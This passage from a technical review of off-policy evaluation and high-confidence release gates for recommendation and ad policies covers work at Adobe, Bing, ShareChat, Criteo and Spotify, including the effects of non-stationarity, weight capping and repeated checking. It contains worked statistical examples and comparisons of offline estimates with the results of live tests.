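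The policy can get worse from one training round to the next, so the researchers also used the lower bound during training. They split the random visitors into a validation set and a test set, computed each round's bound on the validation set, and kept the policy with the highest bound. Choosing the highest bound makes it too optimistic, so they evaluated the final policy on the test set. They also evaluated the greedy policy on the test set, so anyone who released whichever policy looked better would need to correct for having tested two.

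Both policies also depended on discarding most of the variables describing a visitor. *Ad Recommendation Systems for Life-Time Value Optimization* (Theocharous, Thomas and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), a shorter companion paper on the first bank, reports no improvement over random offers when the forest used all the variables. The greedy policy worked once the researchers kept only the most informative 20%. The long-term policy needed even fewer, because only about 5% of visits were return visits.

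### Clicks per visit and clicks per visitor

A website can measure success by clicks per visit or by clicks per visitor, and the two measures can favour different policies. Theocharous and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example. Under one policy, half the visitors click on their first visit and nobody comes back, which gives 0.5 clicks per visit and 0.5 per visitor. Under another, four visitors make 17 visits between them and click six times, which gives 0.35 clicks per visit but 1.5 per visitor.

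A car maker could see this pattern if it first showed people a finance deal and a service package instead of offering an immediate discount. More visits would end without a click, but people might come back more often and eventually buy more.

At both banks, the greedy policy led on clicks per visit and the long-term policy led on clicks per visitor. Each policy was designed to do this, but the result is weaker evidence for long-term planning than it seems. If 5% of visits are return visits, 200,000 visits come from about 190,000 people, and a policy's clicks per visitor are only about 5% higher than its clicks per visit. Unless the long-term policy brought many more people back, the ranking could change between the two measures only if the policies were within a few percent of each other. The researchers compared separate bounds for each policy and did not compute a bound on the difference,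 which is needed to determine which policy was better.

The plots also compare both policies with random offers, not with the targeting strategy that served at least 90% of the visits. A policy can beat random offers and still be worse than the strategy the bank already uses, so that strategy should have been the baseline for a release decision.

### How wide the bounds were

Theocharous and colleagues plot the bounds as curves, which they call risk plots, but do not print the values. The curves cover roughly 0.04 to 0.06 clicks at the first bank and 0 to 0.015 at the second. We can roughly estimate the margins from these scales and the amounts of data, using the formulas from the first section. The table is based on the assumptions that half of the random visits went into the test set and that each visit came from a different visitor.

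| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Test visits | 10,000 | 125,000 |
| Estimated clicks per visit, assumed | 0.050 | 0.0100 |
| 95% lower bound, Student t | 0.041 | 0.0085 |
| 95% lower bound, exact | 0.030 | 0.0069 |
| Improvement needed to pass, Student t | 21% | 17% |
| Improvement needed to pass, exact | 66% | 46% |

The second bank had over 12 times as much test data, but its bounds are only slightly tighter in relative terms. Clicks were rarer there, and with 12 offers instead of 7, the randomly chosen offer matched the new policy's choice in a smaller share of visits.

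The published comparison is consistent with this. The exact bound was the loosest, the t bound was tighter, and the bootstrap bound was slightly tighter still. In the companion paper, Theocharous and colleagues write that the approximate bounds seemed to rank the policies clearly, and that they expected the exact bound to improve with more data. On the plot that compares all three bounds, which is from the second bank, the labeled confidence levels only go up to 90%, where the t margin is about a fifth narrower than at 95%.

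The approximate bounds are probably more trustworthy here than they were for trajectories of 10 or 20 visits. At the first bank, about 1,430 of the 10,000 test visits would have matched the offer that the new policy chooses most often. At a click rate of 5%, about 70 of these would have led to a click. Those clicks all have the same weight and make up 90% of the estimate, and a total based on 70 similar events is already close to normally distributed. The exact bound would be much looser here because it protects against a long tail that these data mostly don't have.

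### The cost of keeping some random choice

The tested policies showed their top-ranked offer with probability 0.9 and divided the remaining 0.1 among the others. This randomness made them easier to evaluate but less effective, as with the mixtures in the advertising simulator. Theocharous and colleagues therefore advise using the same amount of randomness in any two policies being compared.

The arithmetic for a single visit to the second bank's website shows how these effects balance, assuming click rates are low and don't vary much between offers.

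| Probability of showing a non-favourite offer | Old visits worth one new visit | Improvement over random given up | Visits needed to certify the improvement, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | None | 1 |
| 0.1 | 9.7 | 11% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 55% | 1.3 |

More random choice made an improvement easier to certify in the simulated trajectories of 20 visits, but it doesn't here, because most people visited only once, which left only one importance weight to control.

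This level of random choice was far too low for the few people who visited often. Over five visits, one record from the new policy is worth about 87,000 old records with the 0.1 setting and 249,000 without it. The logs therefore provided very little evidence about long sequences of offers, where a long-term policy should have its advantage.

A better reason to keep some random choice is that the new logs will contain examples of every offer for the next evaluation. With the 0.1 setting, each of the 11 other offers still appears in about 0.9% of visits. The randomness reduces the improvement by roughly a ninth for as long as the policy runs. A bank could instead show random offers to a small separate group, as these two did.

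### From the bank logs to the product

Adobe does not appear to have published a live test of either bank's policy, so nobody outside the company can compare the bounds with what the policies would have achieved. A test would have been quick, since the first bank's website had nearly 7,000 visits a day, and about 1,800 visits under the new policy would have given the same precision as its 10,000 random ones.

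The long-term approach did reach Adobe Target. In October 2015, Adobe (2015) listed a customer-lifetime-value algorithm among the product's options. The following March, Adobe (2016) announced a new lifetime-value algorithm and said it worked best on websites with many returning visitors. Taft (2016) reported the launch in *Adobe Target Gains New Mobile, Data Science Capabilities*, but neither his article nor the announcement includes test results. Adobe said in the 2015 post that most clients saw improvements of 20% to 100%, but this refers to automated personalisation in general. The post gives no data and does not mention lower bounds.

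By 2019, Adobe's description of its personalisation algorithm no longer included lifetime value. Adobe (2019) instead describes a combination of random forests, genetic algorithms and two simple methods for trying out uncertain options. Customers can also run a live test, and Adobe recommends splitting visitors evenly between a control group and the personalised version if the goal is to evaluate the algorithm. The low cost of such tests for a website may be why the gate did not become a visible part of the product.

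### A click rate that fell to almost nothing

The bank analyses assume that visitors will behave after a new policy is released as they did when the data were recorded. This assumption failed badly at a large hotel and entertainment company, a case Theocharous and colleagues describe in their 2020 overview. Adobe's software produced a new policy for the company's website. The researchers then collected about 300,000 further episodes under other policies and used importance weights to estimate how the new policy would have done in each hour.

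Within several days, the estimated click rate fell from about 10% to nearly zero around the middle of the data, then climbed back almost to where it began. A t test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave p = 1.6 × 10⁻³³, so such a large difference would almost never arise if the true average had stayed the same.

The test detects a change but does not identify its cause. Visitors may have lost interest in the promotions, different people may have come to the website, or a fault in recording clicks could have produced much the same result. Whatever the cause, an average over the whole period is a poor description of almost every hour in it.

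For example, suppose the true click rate was 10% for the first third of the visits, 1% for the second and 9% for the last, which averages 6.7%. With 300,000 records, even if ten old records give only as much information as one new one, the t margin is about 0.25 percentage points and the 95% lower bound is about 6.4%. That bound is precise and probably correct for the average over those days. But if the next week resembles the middle third, the policy's click rate will be 1%.

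The harm done by a change over time depends on its direction. Thomas and colleagues examined three years of orders from another Adobe customer's website. They evaluated the policy that had produced the data, so every importance weight was 1 and none of the variation could come from reweighting. Orders per visit rose over the period, and the first 500 days differed from the next 500 at p < 0.005. When the trend is rising, the past average is too low, so a gate based on it may lead to rejecting good policies, while a falling trend may lead to approving bad ones.

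A change that affects both policies equally is less harmful. If nobody clicks on anything for three days, the old policy does badly too, and the new one may still be better. The danger is greatest when the new policy's bound comes from one period and is compared with a fixed number from another. Comparing the policies on the same days removes much of this problem. A live test with random assignment does this automatically, but its results still describe only the days on which it runs.

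### Forecasting the next hour

Thomas and colleagues proposed treating the policy's performance as a time series and forecasting its next value. They compute a separate importance-weighted estimate for each period, then fit a standard forecasting model called ARIMA, which predicts the next value from recent values and recent forecast errors and can also follow a trend. The usual approach averages all past estimates, so it lags behind any trend.

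To test the idea, the researchers moved through each log in order, predicted the next point from everything before it, and compared the prediction with the estimate for that point. The table shows the typical error, measured as root mean squared error. The hotel figures come from the 2020 overview, and the rest come from the 2017 paper. The hotel and financial figures are in clicks per visit, and the other two are in orders per visit.

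| Website | Error of the past average | Error of the forecast | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel company | 0.036 | 0.025 | 31% |
| Company with large changes | 0.0068 | 0.0033 | 51% |
| Company with mild changes | 0.00029 | 0.00025 | 14% |
| Financial company | 0.012 | 0.012 | None |

At the financial company, the researchers found little sign of change over time, and forecasting neither helped nor hurt. Forecasts may therefore be safe to use even when nobody knows whether conditions are changing.

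The true performance in each period is unknown, so each error is the difference between two estimates. Even a perfect forecast would have an error above zero, because the estimate it is compared with is noisy. This noise adds about the same amount of error to both methods, so the forecast's real advantage is probably larger than it appears in the table.

An average of all past data is easy to beat when the click rate swings between 10% and zero. An average of the last few hours would have been a harder test, but the papers do not report one. The forecasts also covered only the next step, which for the hotel was an hour, whereas a company releasing a policy needs forecasts for the coming weeks. An error of 0.025 is 2.5 percentage points on a click rate that never rose much above 10%, which could easily hide the difference between a good policy and a bad one.

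A forecast also does not provide a high-confidence lower bound on future performance. The 2020 overview notes that such a bound would require high-confidence forecasting, which it calls infeasible in complete generality.

### What a guarantee about the future must assume

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the environment can change in any way, a policy's future performance could be anything from the worst possible value to the best, whatever the records show. Every guarantee about future performance therefore requires an assumption that limits how the environment can change.

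One natural assumption is that the environment changes only a little from one episode to the next. Chandak and colleagues prove that this is too weak to be of much use. Let γ be the discount factor, which multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay, and let rewards lie between −R and R. Suppose that from one episode to the next, the probabilities of what follows an action change by at most ε in total, and average rewards by at most η. A policy's performance can then change per episode by up to

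γRε/(1 − γ)² + η/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, as in the bank study, R = 1, ε = 0.01 and η = 0, the limit on the change in performance is 0.9 per episode, and the largest possible return is 10. After a dozen episodes, the limit exceeds the largest possible return, so it no longer constrains performance. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 99 after a single episode, and the largest possible return is 100. Chandak and colleagues show that the formula can't be tightened in general by giving an example in which performance changes by exactly this amount.

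They therefore assume that each policy's performance itself follows a smooth curve over time, plus independent noise. The curve must be a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, such as sine waves of different lengths. Their method uses importance weights to estimate the policy's performance in each past episode, then fits the curve to these estimates and extends it into the future. It estimates the uncertainty of this forecast with the wild bootstrap, which refits the curve many times, each time randomly perturbing the deviations from the original fit.

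Because the old policy's future performance is also uncertain, they release the new policy only if the lower bound on its future performance is above an upper bound on the old policy's. To keep the total error rate at 5%, each bound may be wrong at most 2.5% of the time. If the two estimates are independent and equally noisy, this test needs about 2.8 times as much data as a single 95% bound on the difference between the policies.

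The guarantee doesn't cover sudden jumps or changes that the policy itself causes. Jumps are a concern for websites because media coverage can rapidly change public opinion of a product, as Theocharous and colleagues point out. An analyst can check whether a smooth curve fits past data, but not whether it will keep fitting.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) deals with changes that the policy causes. In its example, a robot earns 8 a day by walking or 10 by running, but running wears out its motors. If each day of running cut all later earnings by 1%, then after 23 days a robot that always ran would earn less per day than one that always walked. A method that treats the wear as the result of outside causes would recommend running every day. Websites can have the same problem if visitors tire of an offer they see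 too often.

Their method uses importance weights twice, once to estimate what the new policy would have earned in each episode, and once to estimate how using it would have changed the next episode. The second set of weights adds more noise. The method also assumes that the rule governing the changes stays fixed, and that a policy's recent performance is enough to predict how its performance will change next. It estimates future performance without providing a guarantee.

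More recent work uses repeating patterns. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Kawamura and colleagues (2025) argue that extending a fitted curve into the future often causes large errors, and that past data are more useful when they come from similar times. To predict next Saturday, their method gives extra weight to past Saturdays. If visits are spread evenly over the week, each Saturday record gets an additional weight of 7, and records from other days get zero. A fitted model of the rewards captures some of what this weighting misses, such as a gradual change from one Saturday to the next.

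The analyst can choose how finely to divide time or let the method choose from the data. Narrow categories, such as Saturday evenings in December, make the past records more similar to the target but leave fewer of them. The target's category must also appear in the log, so records from July can't reveal a Christmas effect. In simulations by Shimizu and colleagues, their method did about as well as methods that ignore time when the repeating pattern accounted for a fifth or less of the expected reward.

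They also tested it on logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, training policies on a month of data from July and early August 2020 and evaluating them on the following month. The reward was the share of a video that a user watched, which can exceed 1 if the user replays it. Their best version scored 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best of the other methods. But the scores had standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31 over ten runs. If the runs were independent, the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.22. The scores are also off-policy estimates, because the new policies never ran.

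Using this method in a gate would require a lower bound as well as an estimate. The usual formulas could account for the noise in the past Saturdays but not for differences between last month's Saturdays and next month's, so the analyst would have to assume a limit on those differences.

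## Search advertising and content feeds: offline intervals compared with live tests

Unlike Adobe, several companies have published estimates from logged data alongside live tests of the same policies. They mostly treat each page, banner or user as a single decision, which avoids the long products of weights that made evaluation on Adobe's 20-visit trajectories require so much data.

### One decision instead of twenty

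In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) randomised a setting in the auctions that choose advertisements for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. For each page of search results, the software multiplied the setting by a new random number. The multipliers had a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1. Their logarithms were normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ = 0.3, so about 95% of the multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74.

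To estimate what would have happened with an average multiplier of ρ instead of 1, one weights each page by how likely its multiplier is under the new distribution, relative to the old one. The mean squared weight is then

exp( (ln ρ)² / σ² ),

which is roughly the number of old records worth one new record. For a chain of 20 independent draws, the exponent is 20 times as large.

| Change in the setting | Old records worth one new record, one decision | Old records worth one new record, 20 decisions |
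|---|---|---|
| Cut by 18% | 1.5 | 6,300 |
| Cut by 30% | 4.1 | 1.9 trillion |
| Cut by half | 208 | About 10⁴⁶ |

Bottou and colleagues collected 22 million pages in five weeks. For an 18% cut, these are about as informative as 14 million pages recorded under the new setting. If the same pages had formed 1.1 million trajectories of 20 pages each, they would be about as informative as 170 trajectories recorded under that setting.

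The drawback of this saving is that the analysis counts only what happens on the page. Too many irrelevant advertisements can train people to ignore them or drive them to another search engine, and advertisers may change their bids in response to a new setting. Bottou and colleagues therefore ask what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". They call this the isolation assumption, and recommend tracking other measures, such as human ratings of relevance, that might reveal when it fails. Even a valid bound on clicks per page can lead to the choice of a policy that loses users over the following year.

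### What a different reserve would have earned at Bing

The setting was the reserve. When someone enters a query, Bing scores each eligible advertisement at roughly the advertiser's bid times the estimated probability of a click. Only advertisements that score above the reserve can appear in the mainline, the most prominent part of the page, so a lower reserve puts more advertisements there.

The multiplier varied from page to page, so the log contains pages with many different reserves. Pages that drew a multiplier near 0.8 show how people respond when the reserve is about 20% lower, and the weights make those pages count for more. Nothing about the user or the query influenced the draw, so no hidden cause can confound the comparison. Analysts can also use the same log to study changes that nobody had in mind when collecting it, such as a reserve that depends on the query.

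Bottou and colleagues checked the estimates with a live test. During the same weeks, they ran a second group of pages, equal in size to the first, with reserves about 18% lower. Mainline advertisements, clicks and revenue per page all closely matched the estimates.

This is good evidence that the weighting works, but it covers only one setting, well inside the range that the random multipliers explored. The two groups also ran at the same time, so the test could not reveal errors caused by behaviour changing over time. Bing assigned pages to groups without regard to who was searching, so the same person could see pages from both. If extra advertisements gradually put people off, the results of both groups would have been affected, so the test did not check the isolation assumption.

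A third group ran without random multipliers, to measure the effect of the randomisation. The multipliers slightly increased the number of mainline advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

### One interval for noise and another for missing situations

An estimate from logged data can be uncertain because there are too few records, or because the records barely cover the situations the new policy would create. Bottou and colleagues compute a separate interval for each source of uncertainty.

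They first discard every page whose weight exceeds a limit R. They set R to the fifth largest weight in the data, though they admit that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. Let Ŷ be the average weighted outcome, with discarded pages counted as zero. The outer interval, Ŷ ± ε, accounts for the sampling noise in this average.

The inner interval covers what the discarded pages might have contributed. Importance weights average 1 if nothing is missing. If the remaining weights average only Ŵ, the new policy would spend about 1 − Ŵ of its time in situations that the data barely cover. Nobody knows what would happen there, but if outcomes must lie between 0 and M, those situations add between 0 and M(1 − Ŵ) to the average. With a further allowance ξ for sampling error in Ŵ, the combined interval runs from

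Ŷ − ε to Ŷ + ε + M(1 − Ŵ + ξ).

For example, suppose a page can receive at most one click, Ŷ is 0.100, ε is 0.001 and Ŵ is 0.97. Ignoring ξ, the interval runs from 0.099 to 0.131. Collecting more pages in the same way would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the width comes from missing situations. The experimenters would need to randomise the setting over a wider range to narrow it much. If ε were large and Ŵ close to 1, they would need more pages instead.

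A gate uses only the lower end of the interval, Ŷ − ε. Like Thomas and colleagues' truncated bound, it treats the missing situations as zero, so it remains valid when coverage is poor.

Bottou and colleagues plot the widths of their intervals but give no numbers. The inner interval widens sharply once the reserve leaves the range covered by the multipliers. As a rough guide to the outer interval, if people clicked on one advertisement per ten pages, the 95% margin on the click rate would be about 0.2% of its value for an 18% cut and 2% for a 50% cut. Revenue is noisier because advertisers pay high prices for a few very competitive queries.

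They also narrowed the inner interval using the same records. Users see the advertisements but not the reserve, so a page's weight can be based on how likely each policy was to produce the advertisements on it. Suppose a page would have looked the same with any multiplier between 0.7 and 1.2. For an 18% cut, weighting by the drawn multiplier gives this page a weight anywhere from 1.6 down to 0.5, while weighting by the whole range always gives it 0.91. Revenue is harder to estimate this way because the price of a click also depends on the scores.

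In another experiment, Bottou and colleagues randomised the reserve and a second auction setting on 12 million pages over four weeks. They propose choosing the values with the highest estimated lower bound, because the values with the highest estimates tend to be those with the least data. They don't report a live test of the chosen values. Engineers and tuning software at Bing used the estimates and bounds, but the study does not describe a release that depended on meeting a set threshold.

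### ShareChat: a lower bound chooses a candidate

The Indian social media company ShareChat used a lower bound to choose a policy and then tested it on millions of people. In its short-video feeds, a model predicts nine kinds of behaviour for each user and video, such as sharing the video or ending the session. The feeds rank videos by a weighted sum of these predictions. Engineers had repeatedly adjusted the nine weights by hand and used live tests to decide which set to keep.

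In *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024), Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues treated these ranking weights as the action. They randomised the weights for 4.5 million users and recorded behaviour for three weeks. They advise against uniform randomisation when there are many weights, because few draws land near the current values, where most realistic candidates lie. With eight weights, only about one draw in six has every weight within the central 80% of its range. A normal distribution puts more draws near the centre.

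The policy they wanted to release used one fixed set of ranking weights, which probably no user in the log had received exactly. They therefore also counted users with similar weights, giving closer matches more influence. Accepting only very close matches leaves few users and a wide interval. Accepting more distant matches narrows the interval but moves the estimate towards the average of all the randomised traffic.

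The search then looked for the set with the highest lower bound. This bound was approximate, based on the normal distribution and corrected for samples in which a few records dominate. In the version that worked best, the correction multiplies the interval's width by about 1/(1 − h), where h is the largest record's share of the weighted total. A record that supplies half the total doubles the width, while one that supplies 1% barely changes it.

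In simulations, the uncorrected 95% intervals missed the true value too often with samples of up to about 10,000 records. The correction reduced the number of records needed for proper coverage by a factor of up to 60 on average. This suggests that the usual approximate intervals are less reliable than the earlier tests with a gamma distribution implied. However, Jeunen and colleagues counted intervals that were entirely above or entirely below the true value, and only the first kind of error affects a gate.

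The choice of reward mattered as much as the formula. ShareChat ultimately cared about retention, but the interval for retention included increases of up to 300%, implausibly large for any change to a feed. Jeunen and colleagues therefore used a "learnt reward", a combination of metrics fitted to past live tests so that it responds to real improvements with less noise. With moderate smoothing, the 95% interval for this reward was entirely above the average of the randomised traffic. They treated this as grounds for running a live test of the candidate rather than for releasing it.

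It would have been a weak check in any case, because a policy only had to beat the randomised traffic, which may well have performed worse than the weights in production. Jeunen and colleagues also looked at the interval for several amounts of smoothing, and do not mention testing the chosen policy on separate records.

They then ran two-week live tests on two platforms. The table shows 95% intervals for the change relative to the production weights, corrected for testing several metrics.

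| Metric | First platform, 6.4 million users | Second platform, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The learnt reward improved on both platforms, so the offline analysis predicted the direction correctly. Its accuracy on the size of the gain is harder to judge, because the offline gain appears only on a chart and has a different baseline. On the first platform, the live gain was only about 0.15%. Judging by the noise in that test, and assuming that it split users evenly, old records could certify a gain this small only if they were equivalent to more than half a million users under the new policy. Requiring close matches on nine weights at once is unlikely to have left that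 many out of 4.5 million. The offline gain was therefore probably much larger than the live one, perhaps because the randomised traffic was an easier baseline to beat.

### Bounding the difference directly

In *Δ-OPE* (2024), Jeunen and Ustimenko directly estimate the difference between a new policy and the one in production, the kind of comparison the bank study lacked. Each record's weight is the new policy's probability of the recorded action minus the production policy's, with this difference divided by the action's probability under the policy that collected the data.

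The coffee shop example shows why this helps. Suppose the app now sends the matching coupon with probability 0.8, and the owner is considering raising this to 0.9. The owner has 10,000 one-week records from the earlier coin toss. Members come in 55% of the time after a matching coupon and 45% of the time after a mismatch. The true average is then 0.53 under the current policy and 0.54 under the new one, a gain of 0.01.

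| Quantity estimated | Weight for a match | Weight for a mismatch | Variance per record | One-sided 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.013 |
| Current policy | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.011 |
| Difference | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

If the estimates equal the true values, the new policy's lower bound is about 0.527, so the policy fails against a bar of 0.53. The lower bound on the difference is about 0.008, which is above zero, so the same policy passes that test with the same data.

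Both estimates in the example rely on the same members, so luck affects them in nearly the same way. If unusually many members with matching coupons come in, both averages rise, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the error. In general,

variance of the difference = variance of new + variance of current − 2 × covariance,

which here is about 0.61 + 0.46 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.02 before rounding. Estimating the difference is more precise than estimating the new policy alone whenever the covariance is more than half the current policy's variance. This is usually true of two similar policies but may not be true of very different ones.

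Some of the method's weights are negative, so the truncated bound from the first section, which requires non-negative values, no longer applies directly. Jeunen and Ustimenko instead use normal approximations, which do not give an exact bound.

In one simulation, the true difference between two policies was 0.005. Their separate intervals overlapped in every setting tested, while the interval for the difference could detect the improvement. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the interval for the difference, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant.

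They also tested the method live on a ShareChat platform. In a test with 14.8 million users, a policy chosen by the lower bound on the difference raised the learnt reward by 0.14% to 0.32%. They compare this with the earlier test on 6.4 million users, where a policy chosen by the ordinary bound raised it by 0.04% to 0.27%. The midpoints are 0.23% and 0.155%, a gap only slightly larger than its standard error. The new policy also produced statistically significant changes in more metrics, as one would expect with more than twice as many users. The live results therefore show that the difference bound can find a good policy, but they don't show that it finds better policies than the ordinary bound.

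The same idea can shorten live tests. Jeunen (2026), in *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, notes that when the old and new policies would take the same action, the outcome adds noise to a live test but no information about which policy is better. If two deterministic policies agree on 90% of visits, giving those visits a weight of zero reduces both the variance and the number of visits needed by a factor of about ten, provided that outcomes are equally noisy on the remaining visits.

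Long trajectories weaken this advantage too. If the policies have a 90% chance of agreeing on each visit, independently of the others, only about 12% of users with 20 visits would be treated identically on every visit. For the rest, an early disagreement could affect later behaviour, so the analyst could not safely ignore later visits on which the policies agree.

Jeunen supports the method with a proof and simulations. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also reports more precise live tests when the policies are similar, and *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) uses correlated estimates to reduce the chance of picking the worse policy. All three use importance weights to make a live test more efficient, not to replace it.

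### How well offline estimates forecast live tests

One successful release is weak evidence of how often offline estimates are right. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) compares estimates for 30 changes to Airbnb's search ranking with later live tests of the same changes. The correlation was 0.65. With only 30 changes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8.

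For each live search, Airbnb's system showed the results of one ranking method and also worked out what the other would have shown, so the estimates did not come from old logs alone. This takes much less traffic than an ordinary live test but still exposes some users to the new method. Most of the poor forecasts involved signals that the system updates in real time from a user's behaviour. Both ranking methods received the same signals, so the comparison could miss differences that would build up if each method shaped its own users' behaviour.

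Criteo, a French advertising company, made a larger comparison using conventional logs. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) examined 39 live tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. For each test, they used the old policy's records to estimate how much the new policy would change clicks, then compared the estimate with the change in the live test.

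Criteo's weights were large even though it makes only one decision per banner, because each action is an ordered list of products. With 100 eligible products and six slots, there are about 858 billion possible lists, and two policies can give the same list very different probabilities. In one production test, Criteo wanted to detect a 1% improvement. Keeping the noise below 1% required a cap on the weights below 100, but keeping the worst-case bias below 1% required a cap above 10²³, so no cap gave an interval narrow enough to decide which policy was better.

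The doubly robust estimator could not solve this either, because at a click rate of around one in a thousand, most of the noise comes from randomness in the clicks.

Gilotte and colleagues instead estimated what the capped weights left out. Normalised capping, a common approach, divides by the sum of the capped weights, which assumes that the missing part performs like the rest. In their example, a new policy raises clicks from 10 to 12 among the 10% of customers who are registered and leaves everyone else at 1, so the overall average rises from 1.9 to 2.1. Capping removes 30% of the weight from registered customers and none from the others, so normalised capping gives an estimate of 1.8 and the company rejects the better policy.

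One of their two remedies applies the correction separately to each group of similar situations, and the other applies it separately to each situation. The table shows how the methods performed across the 39 tests, with all weights capped at 100. Precision is the share of policies judged better offline that were also better live.

| Method | Correlation with live change | Precision | Real improvements missed |
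|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Normalised | 0.24 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Normalised within groups | 0.36 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Normalised for each situation | 0.49 | 0.56 | 16% |

The method in the top row is the closest to the truncated bound in the first section. Its estimates were too low to identify most of the good policies because there were so many possible actions. The other methods identify many of these policies by making assumptions about situations the data barely cover, so their intervals no longer have a guarantee.

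Even with the best method, 44% of the policies that looked better offline showed no clear improvement live. That share would be too high if offline results alone decided what to deploy, but Criteo wanted a way to choose which policies to test live, and still based rollout decisions on the live tests. Gilotte and colleagues argue that for this purpose, missing a good idea is worse than testing a bad one, because a bad one runs only for the duration of the test. When the offline check is meant to keep harmful policies from being deployed, approving a bad policy is the worse error.

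These results are also somewhat more favorable to offline estimates than results from ordinary use would be. The old policy's records came from the control groups of the live tests, so the offline estimates and the live results cover the same weeks.

### Narrow intervals around wrong answers at Spotify

Spotify's comparison is smaller but shows more clearly how an interval can mislead. Gruson, Chandar and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms*, tested 12 policies for recommending playlists on the app's home page. Each policy ran live for about 1% of users in the summer of 2018. For each playlist a user saw, the reward was 1 if the user streamed at least one of its tracks for 30 seconds and 0 otherwise.

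The problem was much easier than Criteo's because there were about 200 playlists to choose from. Gruson and colleagues made three sets of estimates from 1.34 million production records and one from 6,285 sessions in which users saw playlists in random order. They publish grids showing which of the 66 pairs of policies differed significantly in each set. The last column below counts how many of those differences had the opposite sign in the live test.

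| Method | Rank correlation with live test | Pairs judged different | Judged in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights capped at 1 million | 0.42 | 27 | 3 |
| Weights capped at 100 | 0.33 | 57 | 19 |
| Capped at 100,000 and normalised | 0.64 | 28 | 2 |
| Random order, no cap | 0.39 | 45 | 10 |

The cap of 100 produced the narrowest intervals and the least accurate results. It removed most of the noise but introduced a bias that the intervals did not include. A third of the differences that were significant under this cap were in the wrong direction, and the policy ranked first came ninth in the live test.

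*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a related error, in which analysts compute an interval without accounting for the variance of the weighted estimator, so the interval is "tight yet wrong". A correct variance formula fixes that error, but it would not have accounted for the bias from capping at Spotify.

The random-order records needed no cap, yet 10 of their 45 significant differences were also in the wrong order. One reason is that the sample was small. Another may be that the analysis assumes a playlist's chance of being streamed doesn't depend on what appears around it, which Gruson and colleagues say is probably untrue.

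The estimates were also too high. The best method estimated that the policy that won the live test would have a streaming rate 2.6 times the baseline's, but its live rate was only 1.56 times as high. All 11 new policies beat the baseline live, and the best method overestimated them all. A rule that released any policy estimated to beat the baseline would have correctly released all 11, but a manager who relied on the size of the estimated gains would have been disappointed.

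Capping is safe when the new policy's estimate is compared with a fixed threshold, but not necessarily when the comparison is a difference or ratio of two capped estimates. If capping lowers the baseline's estimate more than the new policy's, the new policy's advantage looks larger than it is.

Spotify used the estimates to choose candidates for live tests. Gruson and colleagues illustrate the need with a team that can try 200 ideas a week offline but only five live. They simulated many repeated evaluations, accounting for the noise the policies share, and counted how often each policy ranked first. With normalisation and a high cap, the two policies that did best live were among the leading candidates. But they needed the live results to identify the best cap, and a team evaluating new policies would have to choose it in advance.

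Large companies were still using offline estimates in this way in 2026. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) describes importance-weighted estimates as the main offline measure for choosing artwork and video previews. Netflix sets aside some traffic for exploration and records the exact probability of every choice, so the weights are known. *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes a large advertising system that does not record these probabilities, so its engineers can't compute the weights. They use a model of users' responses to decide which policies get one of the few live tests available.

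## Ranking experiments in which the gate is rechecked as data arrive

The bounds described so far assume that they are computed once, on an amount of data fixed in advance. In a running service, records arrive every day, and an operator will be tempted to recompute the bound each morning and release the new policy the first time it passes. Each extra check gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck.

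### What daily looks do to a 5% error rate

Suppose the new policy is slightly worse than the bar, the operator uses a 95% t bound, and the same number of records arrives each day. On the first day, the policy has about a 5% chance of passing. On the second day, the bound uses both days' records, and the chance is again about 5%. Half of those records were also used on the first day, so the two results are correlated, and the policy passes on both days about 2% of the time. The chance of a false release by the end of the second day is therefore about 5 + 5 − 2 = 8%. Extending the calculation to more days gives the following.

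| Daily looks | Chance of a false release |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 30 | About 25% |

For a policy exactly at the bar, the chance of passing the gate at least once keeps rising with each recheck and would reach 100% if the rechecks never stopped. A policy far below the bar is less likely to pass by mistake, because more data pull its estimate away from the bar.

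The simplest fix is to divide the 5% among the looks, as one would among several candidates. With 30 looks, each bound needs a confidence level of 99.83%, which takes about 3.2 times as much data. The operator must also choose the number of looks in advance.

### The Safe Exploration Algorithm

In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) present the Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA), which checks the gate after every decision.

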